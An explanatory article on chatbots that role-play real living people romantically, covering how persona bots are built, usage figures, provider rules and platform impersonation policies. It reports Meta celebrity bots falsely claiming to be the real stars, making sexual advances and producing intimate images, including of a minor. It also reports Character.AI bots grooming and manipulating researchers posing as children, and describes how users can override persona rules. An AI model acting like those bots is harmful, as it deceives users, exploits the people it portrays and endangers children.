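# Chatbots that role-play real living people in intimate relationships: rules, law and enforcement

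## What does it mean for a chatbot to play a real person, and who sets the rules?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The continuation depends heavily on the text before it, so the same model can answer as a helpful assistant, a pirate or a particular person. Character.AI, the best-studied service of this kind, opened to the public in 2022 and lets users create and share characters. Many of these are detectives, demons and cartoon heroes, but others imitate living people, such as singers, athletes, teachers or former partners. Some conversations with the characters that imitate living people are romantic or sexual.

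A *persona* is the name, history, manner and instructions that define whom a chatbot plays. A *persona bot* is a chatbot set up to speak as one particular character or person, and the *person portrayed* is the living person it imitates.

### How a persona bot is built

The persona usually sits in the *system prompt*, a text that comes before the conversation, sets the model's role and rules, and normally stays out of the user's sight. It can be very short. Here is an invented one, for an invented singer:

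> You are Ilse Corvane, the singer. You are 31 and on tour in Europe. You and the user have been dating in secret for six months. You text in lower case, you tease, and you hate hotel rooms. Stay in character.

A general assistant asked how the show went will reply that it is software and played no show. With these lines added, the same model will probably describe a microphone that failed in the second song and say how much she would rather be at the user's flat. If the name belonged to a real star, the prompt could be even shorter, because the model's training text already includes her songs, her interviews and gossip about her. Creators often add a few lines of sample dialogue, which the model copies in rhythm and tone, and sometimes a picture or a cloned voice.

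*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) documents the form people use to create a chatbot on Character.AI. It has boxes for a name (up to 20 characters), a tagline (50), a description (500), a greeting (4,096) and a "definition" (32,000) for backstory and ways of speaking. Creators can also add a picture and choose a voice. Only the name and greeting are required, and the placeholder text in the name box is "e.g. Albert Einstein".

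The researchers also tested whether all this text reaches the model. They made 40 copies of one character, each with its age written in a single box, and asked each copy how old it was; 39 gave the right age and one declined to answer. They then made 50 more copies with conflicting ages in different boxes. No box consistently determined the answer, and some copies gave an age that appeared in none of them. A creator who writes "just a friend" in the description and a flirtatious greeting therefore cannot be sure which the model will follow.

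Most creators write little about their bots. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) found that a third of the bots in its sample had a long description and only 4% had a definition.

A private person is harder to imitate because the model's training text contains little or nothing about them, so the user has to supply the material. *Social Media Clones* (2025) includes a template of a few lines for doing this. It begins "You are [Target]" and tells the model to follow the target's style in a pasted conversation, match the average length of the target's messages, and give the target's name only when asked. The targets in that study provided their own messages, but the template would work just as well on messages that someone else pasted in.

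Newer tools automate the work. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program that turns chat logs, emails and screenshots into files that an AI agent can load. One file records how a person works and another how the person talks and behaves. If the user objects that "he would not say that", the program stores the scene, the wrong line and the right one, and rebuilds the persona. It has ready-made settings for colleagues, celebrities and relationships, and *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* states that the relationship setting needs stronger assumptions about consent and privacy. A similar tool, *mimeo* (2026), needs only the name of a public expert and finds the source material itself. It also checks longer quotations against the sources and drops those that do not match.

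A store of memories from earlier conversations and a set of human-like cues make the chatbot feel more like company, according to Rijo's *Explaining companion chatbot* (2026). Court papers from December 2024 listed typing indicators, "um" and "uh", and programmed pauses at Character.AI. Some users add such cues themselves. 凤凰网's *分手后最狠的一招* (2026), a Chinese feature on people who build copies of their former partners, mentions users who found the replies too quick and delayed each one by several minutes, as if the other person were cooking or in the shower.

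### What people use them for

The most visible use is fan role-play with a celebrity. It continues the older practice of real-person fiction, openly invented stories about real people, but the character now replies to the user. One bot in Kieserman and colleagues' sample, titled "CEO Jungkook and you're his assistant", casts a member of the Korean group BTS as the user's employer and possible lover. Its page showed about 25 million interactions.

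Imitations of people the user knows draw less attention. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) studied Character.AI's official community on the chat service Discord, where half of the 4,172 people who introduced themselves gave an age between 13 and 17. It sorts the characters that young users make into seven types, including "Icons", which copy public figures and fandom characters, and "Proxies", which stand in for someone in the user's own life. The Proxies included a friend, an English teacher and "any characters with my crush's name". *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) notes the same habit among users of Replika, an app that gives each user a single companion to customise.

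Chatbot copies of former partners became a minor trend in China in 2026. Zhang (2026), in *China trend of AI replicas of exes sparks debates about emotional cheating*, traces the trend to developers who adapted the colleague program into Ex-partner.skill. Users upload chat logs, posts and photographs, then refine the copy with memories of trips and old arguments. Users who could not install the program paid others 25 to 45 yuan (about four to seven US dollars) to do it. 凤凰网 quotes a persona that needs hardly more detail than the invented singer did: first love, three years together at university, talkative, fond of late-night voice messages, still "likes" posts after the break-up.

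Some users want practice more than company. Zhang reports that people fed the program chat logs and meeting notes from their bosses to rehearse difficult situations at work. 404 Media's *This Chatbot Promises to Help You Get Over That Ex* describes Closure, a start-up whose bots play a former partner, friend or job recruiter who vanished without explanation and now apologises. Rehearsal and romance are hard to tell apart by what goes into the bot, because the same file imitating a manager's writing style can be used to practise asking for a pay rise or to pretend to date the manager.

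Satire uses a recognisable person to make a point about that person. Few examples appear in the research on these sites. The nearest thing Blake and colleagues found was a taste for taboo jokes. For instance, a bot named Offending Everybody, modelled on a YouTube channel, borrows the channel's humour without obviously mocking anyone.

A *licensed copy* is a persona bot made with the agreement of the person it portrays. That agreement may be a celebrity's contract, but it can also be informal. For example, a 17-year-old told the Discord group that a friend had made a bot of herself and wanted him to chat with it.

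At the other end are bots made to hurt the person they portray. A creator might publish a humiliating version of a classmate, or use a copy of a former partner to continue a pursuit that the real person has ended. The developers of such tools have anticipated this misuse. The public description of *Ex-Partner.skill* presents the program as a tool for reflection and healing and includes the warning "Not for harassment, stalking, or privacy invasion." Such a warning does not prevent anyone from using the program for those purposes.

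### How many there are

Character.AI is a *character marketplace*, a site where users publish persona bots for others to use, and its public pages are the main source of numbers on these bots. Lee and Joseph crawled the site from July 2024 to January 2025 and collected about 3.0 million characters. They analysed the greetings of the 2.1 million that were in English and longer than 50 letters. To find out whom the bots represented, they extracted personal names and titles from the greetings, grouped those that tended to occur together, used language models to assign the names to fandoms, and checked the results by hand.

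Characters linked to a fandom had gathered 22.3 billion interactions, most of them with characters from animation, video games and other fiction. Roughly a tenth, or 2.2 billion, were with bots of real people. Members of K-pop groups accounted for 6.6% of the total, other celebrities (many of them YouTubers) for about 2.4% and athletes for 1.1%.

The 2.2 billion figure may count messages rather than conversations. Lee and Joseph interpret the counter on each character's page as the number of separate chats, but Kieserman and colleagues, who recorded what appears to be the same counter, describe it as the total number of messages exchanged. The second reading seems likelier because the most popular character in the earlier crawl had a count of 457 million, on a site with some 20 million monthly users. If so, the number of conversations with real-person bots is much smaller than 2.2 billion,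 though still very large.

The sample covers only public bots. The crawl began with creators featured on the home page and moved on to the accounts they followed, which favours popular and active creators, and it took at most five characters from each. A software fault left out nearly 200,000 characters with long greetings. The method also ignored any name that occurred in 25 greetings or fewer. Unlike celebrities, private people such as somebody's former girlfriend rarely pass that threshold, so the 2.2 billion leaves out almost all imitations of them.

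Kieserman and colleagues made a larger crawl between April and August 2025, which reached 5.76 million bots from about 338,000 creators. They examined 2,468 bots in detail, made up of the 1,468 most popular and a random sample of 1,000. Among the popular bots, 63% set up an intimate relationship with the user, ranging from marriage to a secret crush, as did 51% of the random sample. These percentages describe what creators wrote, which is not necessarily how the bots behaved. They are also weak evidence about bots of real people, because the site index that the crawl started from lacked some popular bots of living figures such as Elon Musk. Neither study measured romance with real people, so multiplying 63% by 2.2 billion would not give a valid estimate of it.

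The usual figure for the total number of characters is 18 million. Kieserman and colleagues take it from a statistics website, and *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also gives it for 2025. Rijo writes of "more than eighteen million" in May 2026. Because the site is growing, a total that hasn't changed in a year looks more like a copied number than a fresh count. The 5.76 million characters that researchers actually collected is a safer figure, as a minimum.

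### Who is involved, and whose rules apply

A single conversation can involve up to five parties. The *user* types the messages. The *bot creator* wrote the persona and may also be the user. The *host platform* is the app or site where people make, share or use the bot. The *model provider* trained the language model and sets conditions for its use. Character.AI is both host platform and model provider, while many smaller apps rent a model from another company. The fifth party is the *person portrayed*, who may not know that the bot exists.

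Users disagree about who is to blame when a chatbot misbehaves. Kieserman and colleagues read 2,078 Reddit posts and found that some people blamed the platform, some the bot's creator, and some the user who had steered the conversation that way. The rules likewise come from several sources.

Model providers write usage policies that bind anyone who builds on their models, and they can enforce them even when a chatbot's host and user both want it to continue. In an early case, OpenAI cut off access to its model GPT-3 for Project December, a website where people could create a chatbot of anyone, real or fictional. The site had become known in 2021 when a man used it to talk to a simulation of his dead fiancée. According to *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025), OpenAI cited concern about bots that mimic real people without explicit consent, a concern that applies to the living as much as to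 the dead.

Host platforms set their own terms for creators and users. These terms may be stricter or looser than the provider's, and platforms enforce them by filtering text, removing bots or closing accounts.

Law applies whatever the companies' terms say, and it is the only one of these sources that can give the person portrayed a claim in court. It varies from place to place. A lawyer in Guangdong told Zhang that using a former partner's chat records or posts without consent could breach Chinese rules on personal information. That objection is to the use of the data, so it would hold even if the bot never said anything offensive.

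The remaining source of rules is the behaviour that a provider trains into the model, such as declining a request or stepping out of character. This training matters most in private use. A person who builds a copy of an ex at home publishes nothing for a moderator to find, and the ex may never hear of it, so the model's response is the only check at the moment of use. That check is unreliable and can be too strict or too permissive. In a group that Blake and colleagues observed, young users said that characters kept turning jealous or romantic even though their written descriptions said otherwise.

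### Three questions that people confuse

Complaints about persona bots tend to combine three independent questions: whether the bot deceives anyone, whether the person portrayed consented, and whether the content is sexual.

Whether a chatbot deceives someone depends on who is reading its messages. Someone who uploads an ex's old messages to create a chatbot knows that a chatbot is replying. 凤凰网 describes users who added such a copy to the messaging app WeChat under the ex's old picture, with a small "AI" tag beside the name that they could choose to overlook. A stranger who receives a message from such an account, or who finds a singer's bot in a marketplace, has not made that choice and may have less information about what is replying.

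Consent must come from the person portrayed, who need not be present. The girl who made a bot of herself consented, but the boss whose meeting notes were turned into a training partner presumably did not. That remains true even if the employee always knew it was a bot and talked to it only about deadlines.

Whether the content is sexual is a fact about the conversation, and it doesn't determine whether the person portrayed consented or whether the user knows he is talking to a chatbot. An adult performer who licenses a chatbot copy of herself for erotic chat has consented to the sexual content, but a subscriber may still be paying because he believes she is typing the replies.

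## What do the companies that make the models forbid?

Providers publish usage policies, which bind people who use or build on a model. Some also publish a behaviour specification, which describes how the company wants the model to respond. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes both. The current version of its *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Its behaviour specification is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. Meta has terms for its assistant, Muse, and separate policies for its Llama models, which anyone can download. The rules of OpenAI and Meta do not show what Google, Anthropic or xAI forbid.

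A user who breaks OpenAI's usage policies may lose access to its services, whereas a model that departs from the Model Spec has a fault that OpenAI can try to correct through training. OpenAI (2025) conceded in the previous version of the Spec that its models did not yet fully match it. So a user who gets ChatGPT to flirt as a famous singer hasn't shown that OpenAI allows it.

### Whose instructions the model follows

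The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override root rules. OpenAI also controls the next level, the system level, and can vary those rules by product or by the user's age. The developer, who builds an app on the model, comes next, followed by the user. Guidelines come last and are defaults that context alone can displace. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two latest versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

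The ranking affects whether a user can remove a persona bot's limits. Suppose an app's developer writes the persona of an invented singer and forbids anything sexual. A user who tells the singer to forget that rule should fail, because the developer outranks the user. If the user writes the same persona and rule in an ordinary chat, both have only a user's authority. A later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal rank, so the user can remove the rule with one message, leaving only OpenAI's rules to restrain the model.

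On a character marketplace, an app could place a persona written by one user in the developer's message, where it would take priority over anything typed by a fan who later opens the bot. OpenAI acknowledges that a model reached through an app cannot know whether the developer and the end user are different people. The model therefore can't tell whether it is talking to the persona's author or to someone who has never seen the instructions.

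Pasted messages have no authority by default. If an old chat log contains a former partner's request for a sexual message, the model should not treat that request as an instruction. But a user can give the log some authority by telling the model to follow its style, as the template in *Social Media Clones* does. The model's own earlier replies also have no authority, so an hour of flirting should not change how it interprets a higher-ranking rule.

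### What protects the person portrayed

In 2025 OpenAI reserved root rules mostly for catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaches of law and attempts to undermine the hierarchy. Mowshowitz says the 2026 version puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws", a shift he thinks is a mistake. The change could help a former partner or colleague whose private messages were used to create a persona. It would help a film star less, because a model can imitate one from published interviews.

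OpenAI also has a short list of red-line principles, which Mowshowitz reports are the same in both versions. One commits the company to protecting individuals' privacy "in their interactions with AI". Read literally, that covers the user but might not cover the person portrayed, who may never have interacted with the bot.

Some of the newer language is broader. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The Spec now rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises care as including attention to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social norms. An actor whose name and manner a bot copies is plausibly one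 of those affected. The relevant norms are harder to identify, because fans who write romances about real people have long had their own, which the actor may not share.

OpenAI's other values can favor allowing such role-play. The company wants its models to help people pursue what matters to them and warns against paternalism. The model may point out that a user might later regret a choice, but it should leave the decision to the user. That makes sense when the user bears the consequences. But in a romance with an imitation of a colleague, the colleague, whom nobody has asked, is the person most likely to object.

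Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they teach the model little about difficult cases. Role-playing a real living person in an intimate relationship is one such difficult case. He also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic's approach presumably leaves more to the model's judgement when no specific rule applies.

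### Sexual content at OpenAI

OpenAI used to prohibit all sexual content, according to Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*. The Model Spec of February 2025 kept an outright ban only for sexual content involving minors. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists erotica among the sensitive material that this version allowed in appropriate contexts. About eight months later, Wilkins reported that OpenAI was moving to loosen ChatGPT's restrictions as well. The report describes a plan, so it is not evidence that ChatGPT has an adult mode today.

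In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI promised a hard line against sexual deepfakes while it explored adult content. It is unclear whether this promise covers text, because a deepfake is usually a realistic synthetic image, video or recording of a real person. A sexual text chat in an actor's name also uses a real identity without consent, but it produces no picture or recording that could pass for genuine. Mowshowitz found the 2026 version similar overall, but that doesn't show whether it kept the deepfake promise or changed its wording.

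Age checks wouldn't close this gap. OpenAI can use system-level rules to treat adults and minors differently, but proof that the user is over 18 doesn't show whether the actor agreed to take part.

### Muse and Llama

Meta has openly defended sexual text chats. In October 2026 its spokesperson Daniel Roberts told WIRED that adults can choose to have adult conversations with Muse, and that the company does not block what it regards as lawful adult behaviour, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣*. Loupia (2026), in *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos*, also reports that Meta stands by the explicit chats, while adult creators complain that Instagram repeatedly restricts their accounts. Another Meta spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, replied to such complaints that an adult's private conversation with an AI differs from promoting a service on a social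 network.

Both answers, as 林 reports them, are about what an adult may do in private. They do not address the person whose name the user gives to Muse. This omission matters in practice because *No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) describes Muse sexting in the role of a real adult performer, who was running the test herself.

Meta last updated Muse's terms on 8 September 2026. Users must be at least 18, or older where local law requires it. According to 林, the terms prohibit non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material and content that sexually exploits minors. They also prohibit violating other people's privacy or intellectual property. Users share responsibility for what Muse helps them create or publish.

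That list mentions consent only for images, so an objection to a sexual text chat would have to rely on privacy or intellectual property. The privacy objection is strong if the user has pasted in somebody's intimate messages, but weaker if the scene is invented from public facts about a celebrity, because the bot then reveals nothing true about her private life.

Meta restricts the use of its downloadable models through a licence condition. Anyone who accesses or uses Llama 3 accepts the rules in the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids using the model, or allowing others to use it, to violate the law or other people's rights. The owner of a companion app built on Llama can therefore breach the policy by allowing customers to use the model in these ways.

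Such a condition is difficult to enforce. OpenAI could end Project December's use of GPT-3 because the website depended on access that OpenAI controlled. But people who have downloaded Llama can run it on their own computers, so Meta can't switch off a persona bot built that way, even if it objects.

| Rules | Who must follow them | What they offer someone other than the user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Model Spec, 29 October 2026 | The model | Root-level concern for private information and applicable law; a general duty of care towards those affected |
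| OpenAI: usage policies, 20 November 2026 | Users and developers | Possible loss of access for those who break the rules; legal and ethical duties still apply |
| 林 on Muse's terms, 8 September 2026 | The user | Bans on non-consensual intimate images and on violating privacy or intellectual property |
| Meta: Llama 4 policy | Anyone who uses the model, including for others' use of it | A ban on violating the law or others' rights |

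### A romantic chat with a named actor

Suppose an adult asks a model to play a living film actor. The bot is labelled as an unofficial AI imitation and has no photograph or cloned voice. The two go on imaginary dates and exchange affectionate messages, but nothing becomes explicit.

Under the Model Spec's hierarchy, the model should do what the user asks unless the request conflicts with a higher rule. This chat needs no private information, and the label removes most of the risk that the user is deceived. Applicable law could still rule it out. The value of care is a reason to consider the actor's likely objection, but it doesn't settle how much that objection should count against the user's wishes. These principles could support either playing the part or offering a fictional actor instead.

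Muse's terms seem more favourable to the user. The ban on intimate images does not apply to text, and none of the prohibitions that 林 lists mentions playing a real person. The actor would have to show that the chat invades his privacy or infringes his intellectual property. With Llama, the outcome depends even more directly on the law. The policy protects whatever rights the actor already has, so the same bot could breach it in one country but not in another.

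The companies' positions differ more if the chat turns explicit. Meta has already defended sexual text between an adult and Muse, so explicit content adds little to the actor's case under the terms that 林 describes. At OpenAI, it raises the unresolved question of whether a hard line against sexual deepfakes covers sexual imitation in text alone.

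## How do social platforms apply impersonation rules to chatbots?

Meta trains language models and also owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where users have published persona bots for strangers to find. Both the social network's impersonation rules and the terms of the underlying model apply to these bots.

Social networks wrote their impersonation rules for accounts that pass as someone else. Typically, a fraudster copies a footballer's name and profile picture, then messages his fans to ask for money. A person writes every message from that account and knows he is not the footballer, so moderators can judge the account by its name, its picture and its owner's apparent intent. Networks usually allow parody and fan accounts if they are labelled as such, and often rely on the imitated person to report impersonators.

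### The rules at Meta, X, TikTok and YouTube

Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* policy lets the company restrict or disable accounts, Pages and groups that impersonate someone. It covers using a person's name, image or likeness "with the aim to deceive others", and speaking in a person's voice without authorisation, for example by creating a profile. The second clause doesn't mention deception, so read literally it would cover even an openly unofficial account that posts as a singer. But the policy's stated purpose is to stop accounts that deceive, and Meta may well apply the clause only to those. The policy contains no exception for parody or fans and doesn't mention AI characters. Meta's *Community Standards* apply to AI-generated content in general, but that doesn't settle whether a chatbot counts as an account.

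X has the most detailed conditions for parody. Its *Authenticity* (2025) allows parody, commentary and fan accounts that carry a special label and avoid an avatar identical to the real person's. They must also put a word such as "parody" or "fan" at the start of the account name and in the profile description. X said it tightened these standards in April 2025 to "improve transparency", according to The Star's *Social media site X tightens rules on parody, impersonation, fan accounts* (2025). The account's purpose must be to discuss, satirise or share information. A bot that flirts with fans arguably does none of those things, so it might break the rule even if it carries every required label.

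In September 2025 TikTok prohibited pretending to be someone else unless the account's display name clearly stated that it was a fan or parody account. Separate rules on AI-generated content banned sexualised depictions and any use of a private person's likeness without consent. Everyone under 18 counted as a private person, even if famous. TikTok defined both AI-generated content and likeness in terms of images, video and audio, so the AI rules did not cover text-only imitation. The company has since issued guidelines dated 24 September 2026. ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement* shows that on 25 September the guidelines still included the general duty to label realistic AI depictions of people, but the 2025 definitions may have changed.

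YouTube's *Impersonation policy* forbids using AI to copy someone's voice or likeness so that a channel appears to belong to that person or to have their approval. Fan channels must identify themselves as such in their name or handle. YouTube considers parody as one factor among several when deciding removal requests, and it warns creators that disclosing AI use is "not a free pass" to impersonate anyone.

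None of the four impersonation rules mentions chatbots. The omission matters most at Meta, because its messaging apps have a built-in tool for making chatbots.

### Meta's rules for AI Studio

Meta's AI Studio launched in the United States in July 2024. Its policy let users make an AI version only of themselves, according to Tech.co's *Meta Launches Tool to Create Digital AI Doppelgängers*. In early 2025 Futurism, citing an NBC investigation, reported that the rules barred bots from impersonating living people and let them evoke a real person only if that person had been dead for more than 100 years. NBC still found bots of Taylor Swift and Justin Bieber. Meta said it had removed the bots and was improving its detection.

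Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024) told creators that a bot shared with "Close Friends" or "Everyone" would enter a review queue, and that they would be notified when it went live. Shared bots should therefore have been reviewed before release. A bot set to "Only Me" did not need publishing, so a private bot imitating a former partner would not enter the queue.

### The celebrity bots that Reuters tested

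In August 2025 Reuters published *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* (carried by KSL), which describes dozens of flirtatious bots on Meta's networks that used the names and likenesses of Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway, Selena Gomez and others. Over several weeks of testing, reporters chatted with the bots as ordinary users, observed their behavior and asked them for pictures.

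Users had made many of the bots with Meta's tool, but a product leader in the company's generative AI division had made at least three, including two Swift "parodies" and a version of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton. She had also made bots of invented characters, such as a dominatrix and "Brother's Hot Best Friend". Counters on her bots showed more than 10 million interactions in total. That total includes the invented characters, so it doesn't measure the Swift bots' audience, and it may count messages rather than people. Even so, it fits poorly with the explanation from Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, that she had made the bots for product testing.

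The celebrity bots often insisted that they were the real actors and singers. They routinely made sexual advances and invited the tester to meet them. When told that the tester was single, one of the employee's Swift bots proposed a love story about him and "a certain blonde singer". The employee's Swift bots also invited him to Swift's home in Nashville and her tour bus. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported on a man who died on his way to meet a different Meta bot. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, said that stalkers already threaten stars and that a bot claiming to be a star could encourage an obsession.

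When reporters asked for intimate pictures, bots of adult celebrities produced photorealistic images of the celebrities in bathtubs or lingerie. Users could also create publicly available bots of child celebrities. One played the film actor Walker Scobell, who was 16, and responded to a request for a picture at the beach with a lifelike shirtless image.

Stone said Meta's tools should not have produced intimate images of the adults or any pictures of child celebrities. He blamed the lingerie images on a failure to enforce Meta's policies, which allow pictures of public figures but not nude or sexually suggestive ones. He said Meta prohibited "direct impersonation", but celebrity characters were acceptable if the company had labelled them as parodies. Reuters found that some had no label.

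Stone's explanation appears to conflict with the AI Studio rule that Futurism had described a few months earlier, which did not allow even labelled parodies of living people. Meta may have changed the rule, or it may have been enforcing a looser one than it published. Its removals don't make clear which. The employee's bots disappeared soon after Reuters began testing them. Shortly before Reuters published its report, Meta deleted about a dozen bots, some with parody labels and some without, and Stone declined to comment on why. Meta may have removed the labelled ones because of their sexual content.

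### When the bot contradicts its label

Suppose a user has been chatting for a week with a bot whose profile calls it a Taylor Swift parody. He asks whether it is really her, and it says yes. That answer is more persuasive than the label because it responds directly to his question, in a conversation he has come to trust, while he may have glanced at the profile only once.

This could happen without anyone intending to deceive him. The bot's creator may have added the label in good faith and never told the bot to deny it. The denial came from the model, which at Meta belongs to the platform. A rule against accounts that aim to deceive therefore does not fit this case well.

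The label is there for people who don't know the bot is fiction, and they are the most likely to believe the bot when it denies being a parody. A reasonable defence of the bot is that a fan who has chosen to role-play with a singer may want it to stay in character, as an actor playing Hamlet does, and may find constant reminders tiresome. But this defence relies on the fan knowing it was fiction before she read the label.

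"Parody" also describes these bots poorly. On a network where humans run most parody accounts, the label doesn't show users that software is writing the replies. And a bot that offers users a love affair with Swift isn't joking about her or commenting on her work. If platforms want to keep the exception for chatbots, they need to apply it to the conversation as well as the profile, and withdraw it when a bot sincerely claims to be the real person.

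Even an honest label would address only deception. It would not have given Hathaway any say over the pictures, which Meta's policy prohibited with or without a label. A label also doesn't help when there is no profile to put it on, as in the performer's test of Muse that Cole reported.

### Muse Image and the choice between opt-out and consent

In July 2026, Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator with a feature that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person into an AI picture. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, Meta did not notify people when someone used their likeness, and anyone who objected had to opt out in their settings.

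The advocacy group Public Citizen called Meta's Muse Image AI feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. SAG-AFTRA told its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. The talent agency CAA demanded "clear, documented consent" before anyone used a person's likeness or voice. Meta replied that the tool had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly defended them. Less than a day later, the company withdrew the feature. The Next Web's *Meta killed its Muse Image AI feature three days after launch* quotes Meta's admission that it had "missed the mark".

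Meta defended the content of the pictures, but its critics objected that nobody had asked the people in them for permission. For example, Meta's filters would have allowed an inoffensive picture of an actor at a stranger's birthday party, even though the actor hadn't agreed to it.

A prior-consent system treats people who do nothing as having refused, while an opt-out system treats them as having given permission, even if they have never heard of the feature. Without notifications, they may not hear of it until an embarrassing picture reaches them. Making an account private would also have kept a person out of Muse Image, but that is a poor option for a musician who needs the publicity. An opt-out switch also can't allow some uses, such as a friend's joke, and refuse others, such as a stranger's fantasy, whereas CAA wanted artists to set their own terms and monitor how people used their likenesses.

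If every depiction required prior consent, a politician could block satire by withholding permission. TikTok's 2025 rules offered a compromise for images, video and audio. They required consent from private people and gave public figures narrower protection against misleading, degrading or sexualised depictions. A similar rule for persona bots could require consent from a classmate or former partner before anyone made a bot of them, and from a celebrity before the bot became sexual.

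The parody policy that Stone described gave celebrities less control than Muse Image did. It allowed labelled bots without the celebrity's permission, and he mentioned no setting that would have let Swift refuse one. Meta had earlier created an AI persona with the cooperation of the influencer Kendall Jenner.

### Reporting a bot of oneself

Someone who finds a bot of herself mostly has to use reporting systems made for accounts and images. An Instagram case shows how badly these can work for a private person. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes it in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026). In September 2025 a user posted an eight-second sexualised video of a woman, reportedly made with AI. Meta's automated system flagged it the next day and two users reported it, but at first no human reviewed it. After one of those users, who said the woman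 was a friend, appealed to the Board, Meta's specialists reviewed the video and left it up for adults.

Meta told the Board it had no indication she was "a real person", because she had not reported the video herself. Meta said the video would have broken its rule against non-consensual intimate imagery if she had reported it. Her friend said she had already closed her account. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and concluded that AI-generated impersonation is "non-consensual by default". It also recommended that Meta let trusted friends and relatives report on a victim's behalf, and that it add a separate category for sexualised AI impersonation to its reporting forms.

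That reasoning could help people portrayed by chatbots, but the rule the Board applied covers imagery, so it leaves the same gap for text as Muse's terms do. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* offers a better basis for a complaint about text, because it argues that fabricating a person's likeness without permission is a separate harm from intimate imagery and needs its own policy.

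| Platform | What the person portrayed can object to | What the platform can do | Main obstacle for a chatbot complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | An account that impersonates her; intimate images shared without her consent | Disable the account; remove the images | The impersonation rule doesn't mention AI characters, and the image rule doesn't cover text |
| X | An account posing as her | Require changes to the profile, then suspend the account if it offends again | A correctly labelled parody or fan account may stay |
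| TikTok, 2025 rules | An account without a fan or parody label; AI images, video or audio of her | Remove the content; ban the account | The AI rules leave out text |
| YouTube | A channel posing as her, or using her AI voice or likeness to suggest approval | Remove the channel | YouTube weighs parody and whether she is well known |

Meta also has a feature that helps Facebook creators detect and report accounts that mimic them, according to the Pulse 2.0 news item *Meta*. The feature is of little use to someone who isn't a creator, or whose imitation exists only in another user's private chat.

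A platform can also act on a report only within its own service. If a TikTok account advertises a bot that runs on a companion app, TikTok can remove the account, but the bot will keep running until the app or its model provider acts.

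## What do companion apps and character marketplaces allow?

Persona bots are a sideline for Facebook and Instagram but the main product of character marketplaces and of companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or lovers. These services would therefore lose more users if they adopted a strict rule about real people. Character.AI's rule looks strict, but the company does not define the exceptions.

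### Character.AI's rule

The company's community guidelines forbid users to impersonate "public figures or private individuals" or to use anyone's name, likeness or persona "without permission or outside of permissible contexts". ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition*, which records the wording as of 11 May 2026, notes that the guidelines do not define a permissible context.

The word "or" adds to the uncertainty. A strict reading requires the creator of a singer's bot to have both her permission and a suitable context, while a looser one makes her permission unnecessary if the context is suitable, such as fan fiction. The looser reading fits what the company has tolerated, including the popular Jungkook bot. The Welsh government's guide for families, Hwb's *Character.AI*, tells parents only that characters can be based on real-life people.

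Two other rules are clearer. The terms of service, quoted by Gazetteer SF, prohibit users from submitting recordings of other people's voices, including celebrities', without their consent. The guidelines also require users to keep other people's personal information private, according to ConductAtlas. A copy of a former partner built from private messages and a cloned voice would probably break both rules.

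Character.AI doesn't seem to have enforced any of these rules before bots were published. A bot that the American campaign group ParentsTogether Action published in 2025 was available immediately, with no sign of a safety review.

### The test with child accounts

In 2025 Character.AI restricted which bots minors could use. Futurism reported that the restrictions covered recognisable characters and public figures, and suggested that the company wanted to limit its liability if an imitation of a real person was involved in harm. At that point Character.AI had not promised to verify anyone's age.

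The restrictions had large gaps. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (September 2025), produced with the advocacy group Heat Initiative, described about 50 hours of conversation between Character.AI bots and adult researchers posing as children. The researchers created accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. Each account gave the child's age, except the 12-year-old's, which gave 13, the site's minimum. For each child, the researchers chose ten bots that matched the child's interests and had at least 5,000 previous interactions.

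The researcher talked with every bot for 15 minutes and stated the child's age within the first five. Bots that gave only perfunctory or repetitive replies were excluded. The researcher then had further conversations of 30 to 60 minutes with the other 26.

The researchers logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. They classed 296 as grooming and sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, 98 as violence or other physical harm, 58 as risks to mental health and 44 as racism or hate speech. They counted each bot reply as a separate interaction, so one long scene could add many to the total. The grooming category ranged from simulated sex to flirting, excessive praise and cuddling.

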